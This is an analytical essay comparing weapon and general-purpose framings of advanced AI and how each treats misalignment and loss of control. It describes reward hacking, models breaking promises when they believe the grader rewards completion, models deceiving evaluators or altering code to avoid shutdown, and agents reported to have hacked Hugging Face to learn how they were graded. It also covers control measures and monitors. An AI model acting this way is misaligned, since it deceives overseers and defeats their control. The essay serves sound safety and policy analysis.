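# How weapon and general-purpose framings of AI treat misalignment risk

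## The two framings and the risk they are tested on

Strategists tend to describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) either as a weapon that one state might win with or as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through economies over decades. Planners who see AI as a weapon ask which country will get it first, while those who see it as a general-purpose technology ask which country will adopt it best. Both questions are reasonable, but neither addresses whether future systems will do what their operators tell them to do, which many AI researchers doubt.

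Each description is a framing because it determines which comparisons, risks and policies seem relevant before anyone has looked at a particular AI system. The bomb comparison is influential in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention the comparison with electricity but think it more productive to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies.

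### What makes something a weapon or a general-purpose technology

Economists define a general-purpose technology as one that people use widely, that keeps improving, and that enables complementary innovation in the sectors that apply it (Bresnahan, 2012, *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*). Electricity fits this definition. It reached factories, homes and hospitals, it grew cheaper to generate for decades, and much of what people valued about it came from further inventions such as the electric motor and the refrigerator.

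The third mark explains why adoption can matter more than invention. Bresnahan argues that the inventor of such a technology often cannot tell what it will be good for, because people in other firms and industries know more about its possible uses. Sometimes nobody knows until an early product is on sale and customers start to experiment. If AI is like this, being first to invent it matters much less than diffusion, the spread and productive adoption of a technology through an economy. This is the core of the general-purpose view, which holds that the effects of AI depend on slow adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the rise of great powers in a similar way, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" for related reasons.

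A weapon, such as a missile, is an instrument with an owner, a target and a command to use it. Strategists ask who has it, who else could get it and what would deter its use. On the weapon view, advanced AI is chiefly a source of power for the state that gets it first, because it could provide a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces that idea through several authors, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. Obedience is part of this definition of a weapon, so one that picked its own target or went off without a command would count as defective, and the remedy would be better engineering or a stricter guard.

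Few authors hold either framing purely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars who write about arms races tend to accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and that competition over it as a whole is therefore not an arms race. They still use nuclear history for its vocabulary, for its record of failed policies, or to make ambitious proposals respectable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) views AI through the lenses of nuclear comparison, transformation and continuity. Under the nuclear lens, it lists both AI agents that act "without alignment" and AI that people use for biological or cyber attacks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves open whether human-level AI will remake society or have no more impact than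 the internet.

The two framings are therefore best treated as ideal types. They help show what an author assumes at a given step of an argument. An author can concede at the start that AI is general-purpose and still reason about it as somebody's weapon when discussing who wins.

### Capability, misuse and misalignment

Most of the dispute concerns AI at or beyond human level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but authors set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. With definitions this varied,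 people disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", just after calling AGI a fuzzy thing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that the word is now a marketing term.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Genewein and colleagues instead require a system to be more capable than a large organization of humans. This standard is probably more useful for strategy, since armies and ministries are large organizations.

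Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI system to harmful ends. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. If a hacker tells a coding assistant to break into a power company and it does so, that is misuse, because the system followed its instructions. If an honest engineer asks the same assistant for a new feature, and it adds an unrequested vulnerability that will later let it release code without review, that is misalignment. Shah and colleagues work through this second case as a scenario. They distinguish misalignment from plain mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

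*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some authors locate misalignment in a system's goals and others in its behaviour. This affects what counts as evidence, because people can observe behaviour but have to infer goals. Neither version requires the system to be conscious, since a chess program plays to win whether or not it experiences anything.

Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, and might even make it easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, observe that a system has to follow human instructions reliably before anyone can use it for a catastrophic purpose. Much of what strategists fear from a rival's AI is misuse of this kind, which presupposes that the rival has got the system to obey.

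### How training can produce goals that nobody intended

Modern AI systems develop their goals through training; developers do not write them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system tries something, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. This can go wrong in two well-known ways.

The score an AI system is trained on only stands in for what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the whole alignment problem as the gap between what developers really want and this proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but no more often right. The gap is easiest to close in a field like mathematics, where developers can state precisely what a correct answer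 is and check it independently. Little of the work a government or a company would like to hand over to AI can be checked this way. Progress in AI does not close the gap by itself either, because, as *Alignment via Generalization* argues, more capable models can exploit subtler flaws in the proxy.

The other problem is that the same good behaviour in training can come from different goals, even if every score is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that place" had earned identical rewards, so no one could have told from the training record which goal the agent had learned. Likewise, as long as reviewers are careful, the coding assistant will behave the same whether it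 aims to write good code or to get its code accepted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such goals in a large language model. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Each copy was then given a coding job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader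 as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So over the course of training, the model's honesty had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The models tested were unfinished snapshots rather than a product, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment is still directly relevant to obedience, because when the grader and the developer agree, as they do in ordinary training, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developer.

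The extent of the problem is less certain. Shah and colleagues called the exploitation of flawed scores very common. They were much less sure that training would give a system harmful long-term goals. They rated that anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and in April 2025 they knew of no observed case. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the summer 2026 incidents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. That is a serious finding, but breaking a rule to finish a task is less extreme than pursuing a plan for years.

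For the two framings, where the fault lies matters more than how likely it is. Shah and colleagues stress that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, whereas judging misuse requires looking at how people deploy it. A planner can know exactly which country owns a system and how fast that country's industries are adopting it without knowing anything about the system's goals.

### Losing control at once or by degrees

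Loss of control means that AI acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also of Apollo Research, compared definitions across the field, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees of loss of control: deviations that people can contain fairly easily, great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and human extinction.

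Their survey also found a source of confusion for national security readers. In American defence documents, "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has seized an autonomous or nuclear weapon. An official who understands the phrase that way will think of locks and codes, because the weapon still works as directed by whoever holds it.

People could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden loss, a misaligned system might disable the software that monitors it, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. In a gradual one, firms and ministries would keep handing decisions to AI because each handover saves time or money, until they could no longer take the decisions back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, whether people passively cede it or AI systems actively undermine it. A misaligned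 system could also undermine control slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges the gradual handover of decisions to be the more likely path.

The gradual path to losing control does not require an AI to rebel. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. They also note that control is always relative to somebody. A company's board, for example, may control systems that have left its customers, or its country, with no say.

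The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the sudden kind: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity. The report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems did not meet the first condition. This was before that summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test got into outside companies' computers. Experts still disagree widely about how likely it is that all three conditions will be met. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or higher.

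### Three questions for any view of AI

Three questions reveal what a strategist assumes about AI and misalignment risk. For example, a defence ministry might train an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in foreign networks.

The two framings differ on who the agents are, meaning the parties whose choices decide the outcome. In the weapon framing, they are the ministry and its rivals. The general-purpose framing includes a much larger group of firms, users and regulators, for all of whom the system is a tool. If the system can pursue goals of its own, it is an agent too.

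People could lose control of an AI system if a thief got past the guards, or if an official connected it to something he should have kept it away from. Soldiers and safety engineers know how to think about both kinds of failure. People could also lose control because the training process rewarded the wrong thing, even if every guard was at his post and every procedure was followed.

If the system obeys, the harm first reaches the foreign network. If the ministry deploys it carelessly, the harm may first reach the ministry's own public. A misaligned system starts out on the ministry's computers with the ministry's permissions, so it could harm the ministry first. This is one reason for a third position, the danger-to-builder view, which holds that AGI or superintelligence threatens the party that builds it as much as that party's rivals. Rendall and colleagues use terms from international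 relations to argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that had escaped control might be the one at the top.

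## How the general-purpose view reasons about loss of control

The general-purpose view draws on two bodies of work, and neither gives misalignment much weight. Jeffrey Ding's explanation of how new technologies shift power between states does not depend on what goals the technology itself might have. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do discuss misaligned AI, but they call a catastrophe from it speculative and think the best defences against it are mostly ones that society needs anyway.

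### Ding's diffusion theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding presents his theory as an alternative to an older account, in which a state rises by dominating a few fast-growing industries and collecting the profits until its rivals catch up. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. In his theory, their benefits take decades to show and come from many industries at once. They go mainly to the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it.

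A country's success with a general-purpose technology depends largely on how many people it trains to use it competently. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools across its manufacturing industries, with the help of its many mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where more people had computing skills. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to gain from AI should care less about who has the best model and more about its technical colleges.

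Ding tries to explain how fast one country's productivity grows relative to its rivals'. His explanatory variables are the kind of technology, how widely firms adopt it, and the institutions that train people to use it, but not misalignment. Leaving it out didn't matter in his historical cases, because machines like lathes have no goals. Leaving it out for AI means assuming that the more AI a country adopts, the more it gets of what it wants. If AI systems were misaligned in a way that took years to show, the country furthest ahead on Ding's measures would also be the most exposed.

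In a separate study on safety, summarised by Hatz, Ding examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The study bears on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that stop anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. Those locks protect against people such as a thief or a mutinous officer, but nobody designed them for a weapon with aims of its own.

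Policy writing on the general-purpose side can be just as brief about misalignment. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) classes AGI with electricity and the first digital computers, as an information technology that has military effects only once someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. She expects states to end up with loose norms for it rather than binding treaties, as they did for cyberwarfare. She mentions scheming by advanced models once, as something military testers will have to contend with. This treats scheming as a problem for the system's buyer and assumes that good enough tests will find it.

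### From invention to use

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use the phrase as a description of today's AI, a forecast and a piece of advice. Electricity and the internet are also "normal" technologies by their definition, so the word does not mean minor, and a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that it does not mean predictable either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control, and that this will take neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome and admit they could be wrong.

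Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that inventing an AI method, building a product on it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, each with its own limits on speed. Electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Like Ding, whom they cite, they think spreading a technology is the hard part.

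Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. An earlier paper by the same authors listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, shows one reason for the caution. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

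Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, much less from developing it. How quickly laboratories improve their models therefore does not directly affect these benefits and risks, because the slower steps that follow give society time to notice and fix mistakes. Most of the essay's reassurance about loss of control depends on this point.

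### Control without settling what the system wants

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They see the danger as growing capability giving AI systems more power, and enough power leading to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will get power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power the systems get.

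They would control AI with methods from ordinary engineering and administration. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent make payments. The bank can give the agent access only to the accounts it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. It can also add a circuit breaker that stops all payments above a set total, make transfers reversible for a day, and have a simpler program watch for odd patterns and alert a person to them. None of this requires knowing the agent's goals. Having a person approve every payment would be safer in theory, but they think that person would soon approve payments without checking them, or the bank would lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of overseeing AI in these ways.

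How well control works depends on how capable the AI agent is. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) predicts that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help, and argues that this would make control much more tractable. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is important for safety because a human overseer is a weak safeguard if the AI can manipulate them.

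"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that companies will want control out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper calls for regulation where self-interest isn't enough, as in other dangerous industries.

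The essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so the essay's argument about races between countries covers only civilian AI. It argues that accidents from careless civilian adoption mostly hurt the careless country, which gives states no straightforward reason to race, and notes that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. A defence ministry therefore can't rely on the essay for reassurance about military AI.

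*AI as Normal Technology* can easily leave readers with the impression that there is little to worry about. That impression combines three claims: that a catastrophe is improbable, that it would arrive slowly enough for people to correct it, and that policies to prevent it do more harm than good. A person can hold one of these without the others. For example, someone might think a catastrophe quite likely and still oppose licensing AI models because they believe licences would not prevent it.

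### Is a catastrophe improbable?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a catastrophe will happen, mainly because they think the adoption process filters out unsafe systems. A system has to prove reliable in small decisions before an organization trusts it with large ones. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would shut it down and redesign it at once. A system with so little common sense would therefore never get access to the world's resources.

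This filter should catch clumsy or over-literal systems, but it is less likely to catch one that behaves well because somebody is testing it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control, a researcher there describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid a shutdown. The researcher also warns that a model could go from withholding information to acting against people's intentions while appearing normal most of the time.

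An AI system's good behavior on small tasks does not show how it will behave on a large task that offers opportunities none of the small ones did. Similarly, a clerk who has been honest with the petty cash for ten years has not shown that he would be honest with the payroll on a day when he knew no auditor was coming.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection. In 2025 they noted that leading models already showed some deception, and called it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine the inside of a system, which an employer cannot do with a clerk, and better AI also improves detection. If a deceptive system gets through anyway, important decisions are still subject to financial controls and safety rules. This is a fair answer as long as detection keeps pace with deception. Whether it does has to be measured by something other than a good record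 in small matters, because a system that fools its testers would have the same record as an honest one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is, which is not quite the same as calling it improbable. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurement settled the matter. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because observation today would do little to settle it.

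AI as Normal Technology does not estimate the probability of loss of control. An essay in *At a glance*, its list of key writings, argues that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy. In 2025, AI as Normal Technology explained that such estimates have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model behind them. The same objection would presumably apply to a 2024 survey cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), in which over half of the 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

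The objection that nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of AI is reasonable, but if it is right, nobody can say that the risk is low. This is a reason to learn more about the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top goal by funding research on risks and monitoring how AI fails in use.

### Would there be time to correct it?

One objection to the claim about time is that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. According to a study from August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of those adults used generative AI rarely. It accounted for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours in the same study. A chatbot also costs far less to try than a personal computer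 did.

Those figures are old, but at least one critic has since accepted the economic part of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in May that AI was affecting the labour market slowly. Growth was about average, unemployment was below five percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

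Thompson did not accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that their argument from slow adoption was about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to reorganize. They were writing about human attackers, but a misaligned system that broke into other computers would not have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that a loss of control would be slow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to a similar inference, from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies.

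Danger that arises inside a developer is harder to address under the general-purpose view. The safety filter sits between the developer and its customers, so it can't stop a system from causing trouble in training or testing. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Slow diffusion did not prevent this, because it happened while OpenAI was testing the agents.

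That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which changes their position. They say they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had given too little weight to how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

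These corrections are substantive. The 2025 paper placed the risk mainly in deployment and relied on companies' own interests for much of the control. In the most prominent incident so far, the problem arose during development, at a company with strong commercial reasons to avoid it.

The "continuity hypothesis" is the claim that bad behaviour by AI systems shows itself while it is still fairly harmless. Its proponents think it has held up. The agents were far from causing serious harm when people discovered their behaviour, they were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely, all of which supports the hypothesis. But this evidence covers only systems that people caught, partly because those systems were bad at concealment. More capable ones may be better at it, and nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed.

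The time available also depends on whether AI can take over AI research, since progress inside a laboratory could then outrun everyone outside it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's share of that work to grow gradually, without sudden self-improvement. In August 2026 their newsletter published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an essay with early evidence from two case studies. That evidence fits their expectation, though two cases are little basis for predicting how long agents will remain unable to do such research.

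### Does prevention do more harm than good?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, meaning any attempt to limit how many people can get powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A resilient society relies on spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff to counter AI-written phishing emails. It screens orders for synthetic DNA and tracks dangerous materials to counter AI-assisted bioterrorism. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned system, which would also have to get past them.

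Proponents of the general-purpose view object to nonproliferation, arguing that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and that AI requires no ingredient as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. In May 2026, they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working, and that a society that had relied on them would have few other protections when the restrictions failed.

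Proponents of the general-purpose view also worry about the political effects of restricting AI models, and this is their most persuasive argument. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking. A state with the power to decide which models anyone may publish could use that power for other ends, and proponents see the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying sign. They also expect new digital technologies to keep arriving, each of which could be used to justify emergency powers.

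Some safety proposals concentrate control of AI in a few companies, or give models more access to people's private data so that the models can judge who is asking. On the general-purpose view, these measures help create the powerful systems they are supposed to guard against.

Resilience also has a limit, because society can recover from a shock only if it survives it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem. They think most resilience policies help whatever AI turns out to be, but they admit that some, such as releasing models openly and spreading authority among many regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This is sensible advice if a catastrophe is unlikely or would come slowly, so the case against prevention relies on those claims, at least for the most disputed measures.

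Somebody also has to build resilience. In May 2026 the authors conceded that governments had done little, and that the American federal government was not known for competence at this kind of work. They took this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking, because otherwise governments will resort to more burdensome and less effective measures.

In September, after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan asked for more than they had in 2025, when they expected market forces to be the main reason companies kept AI under control. They wrote that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and proposed standards for how the companies run themselves as a way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents is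 still an unsolved problem and needs new research. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, given the right investment and policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the incidents as primarily a security issue. They would still rather put additional money into control, and they still do not consider alignment the main problem. They think AI safety researchers treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because those researchers assume it will lead to an endless list of risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather name the particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prepare for each. The weakness of this approach is that it protects only against dangers somebody has foreseen, and they acknowledge that they had underestimated how fast AI would improve at cybersecurity.

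### Harder dismissals, and everyday failures

Other sceptics think the whole subject is a mistake. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. His institute, the Internet Governance Project, described an earlier version of his argument in *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024). Mueller argues that extinction scenarios rest on three fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like a human's, that it would have goals and a drive to preserve itself, and that superior powers of calculation would make it overwhelmingly powerful.

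Misalignment can occur even if Mueller is right that AGI is an incoherent idea. The OpenAI model was an unfinished language model that broke its promises after it learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. One can describe this behavior without supposing that the model desired anything. Mueller's doubt that calculation leads to power is better founded, and Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that intelligence and power are different. But operators routinely give AI systems power in the form of passwords, money and network access, so a system does not need to gain it through intelligence.

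Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes belief in AGI largely to investors' interests. The paper describes AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction" that attracts money and attention while its promises remain too distant for almost anyone to check. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argued similarly after the incidents that talk of unprecedented danger attracts funding and that the companies are dodging accountability. Alexander replies that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. His argument is stronger, but people's motives can't show whether an AI system will follow instructions.

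The incidents of summer 2026 led one journalist, who had thought it premature at best to write about AI as a threat to human existence, to take up the subject in DT Next that August. Lind (2026) still dismissed the alarm in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) reject the popular description of the incidents but add that the systems still pose risks.

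Part of that disagreement is about wording. The cognitive scientist Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that phrases such as "going rogue" make control harder than it already is, and the magazine observed that they also draw attention away from the people who build the systems. These points are compatible with worrying about misalignment, since a developer is as responsible for training a system towards the wrong goal as for failing to secure it.

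Several of these writers worry more about how people will use AI than about AI acting on its own. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects some humans to use AI to oppress and kill others. Grossman (2026) writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that the problems are "widespread and multiplying" and that none involves a "digital demon". Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover.

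The general-purpose view is strongest on everyday failures like these. Epic's sepsis tool and New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law, both failed because people deployed them without adequate testing. The sepsis tool did not threaten national security, and the chatbot had no hidden goal. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a February 2026 paper on this problem. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary, the paper recommends that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Kapoor and Narayanan's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on the harms AI does now, such as deepfakes and misinformation, as a legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review.

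## How the weapon view keeps AI an instrument of its owner

The weapon view concerns systems far more capable than a hospital's sepsis tool or a city's chatbot, so it would matter much more if one disobeyed. Most versions of the view still take obedience for granted. They assume that a state possesses any system it builds, and that a system obeys the state that possesses it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version is more careful. He treats obedience as an unsolved problem, but he assumes that a country ahead of its rivals can give up part of its lead to gain time to solve it.

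Aschenbrenner did technical alignment research at OpenAI until the company fired him. Soon afterwards, in June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) published an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. It went viral, according to Fortune (2025), and he turned it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

### A weapon that does research

In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon people will ever develop. Its power would come mainly from research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, would work day and night and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

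Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence could mean. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. However, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

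The coalition's guided bombs and tank sights had no goals of their own, so whoever held them could use them. The "weapon" in this argument is more like a workforce than a missile. Automated scientists would give a state a decisive advantage only if they worked for that state and reported honestly on what they had built, and owning the data centre they run in does not guarantee either.

Aschenbrenner's warning about dictators depends even more on obedience. He imagines a ruler whose robotic army and police are "programmed to be perfectly obedient", which would end coups and popular rebellions. Elsewhere in the series, he writes that nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligent system will follow even a simple rule such as not lying. A dictator would face the same problem, and rushing would make it worse.

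The warning is still partly valid, because a dictator might solve the alignment problem or steal a system that somebody else had aligned. If he failed, the result could be dangerous for everyone, including Americans. So besides an American or a Chinese victory, there is a third possible outcome, in which neither government ends up in charge.

### Alignment as an engineering task

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously, which may surprise people who know only his conclusions. In *Superalignment* he calls the reliable control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem. At the time, companies steered their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade the models' outputs. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater could not tell whether the code contained a back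 door. Grading was already getting harder in 2024, when companies that had once paid raters a few dollars were paying experts about $100 an hour.

If a company trained an AI to make as much money as possible over a year, the AI might learn to lie and commit fraud because these sometimes make money. Developers would want to add side constraints such as "don't lie" and "follow the law", but they do not know how to make an AI reliably follow these constraints when they cannot check its work.

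Aschenbrenner still thinks the problem is solvable, and he expects people to muddle through in two stages, starting by aligning systems only somewhat smarter than themselves. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, and AI assistants could point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code. Researchers might also build something like a lie detector from a model's internal workings. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues tested whether a small model could supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. This closed some, but not all, of the gap between the two models.

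Once people trusted these first systems enough, they would set millions of copies to work on aligning the next ones. This second stage would happen during an "intelligence explosion", when AI that does AI research goes from human level to far beyond it, perhaps in less than a year. The first serious failure anyone noticed might then already be a catastrophe. Developers would also have to rely on research by systems whose honesty was in doubt. Aschenbrenner raises this difficulty himself and answers that people would need much better ways to measure alignment than they had in 2024.

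In case alignment fails, he also wants developers to cut the computers off from outside networks, use weaker but trusted models to watch stronger ones, and leave biology and chemistry out of the training data. He wants them to put off the riskiest training methods, such as reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes over long tasks, for as long as they can. He does not expect any of these defences to contain a true superintelligence, but they would leave more room for mistakes.

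This is a serious plan, and its author takes misalignment into account, but he thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, war, and authoritarian governments that could entrench themselves more or less permanently. Someone who ranks the risks this way will accept more danger from the AI itself to stay ahead of a rival.

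### Why the risk becomes a reason to race

The plan needs time, and Aschenbrenner thinks that time comes from being ahead. If the United States led China by two months, he argues, it would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping for safety. With a two-year lead, it could stay ahead while "cashing in" part of that lead, either by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by devoting a large share of its computing power to alignment research. On this reasoning, the danger of misalignment is itself a reason to race, because only a country with a large lead has time to be careful.

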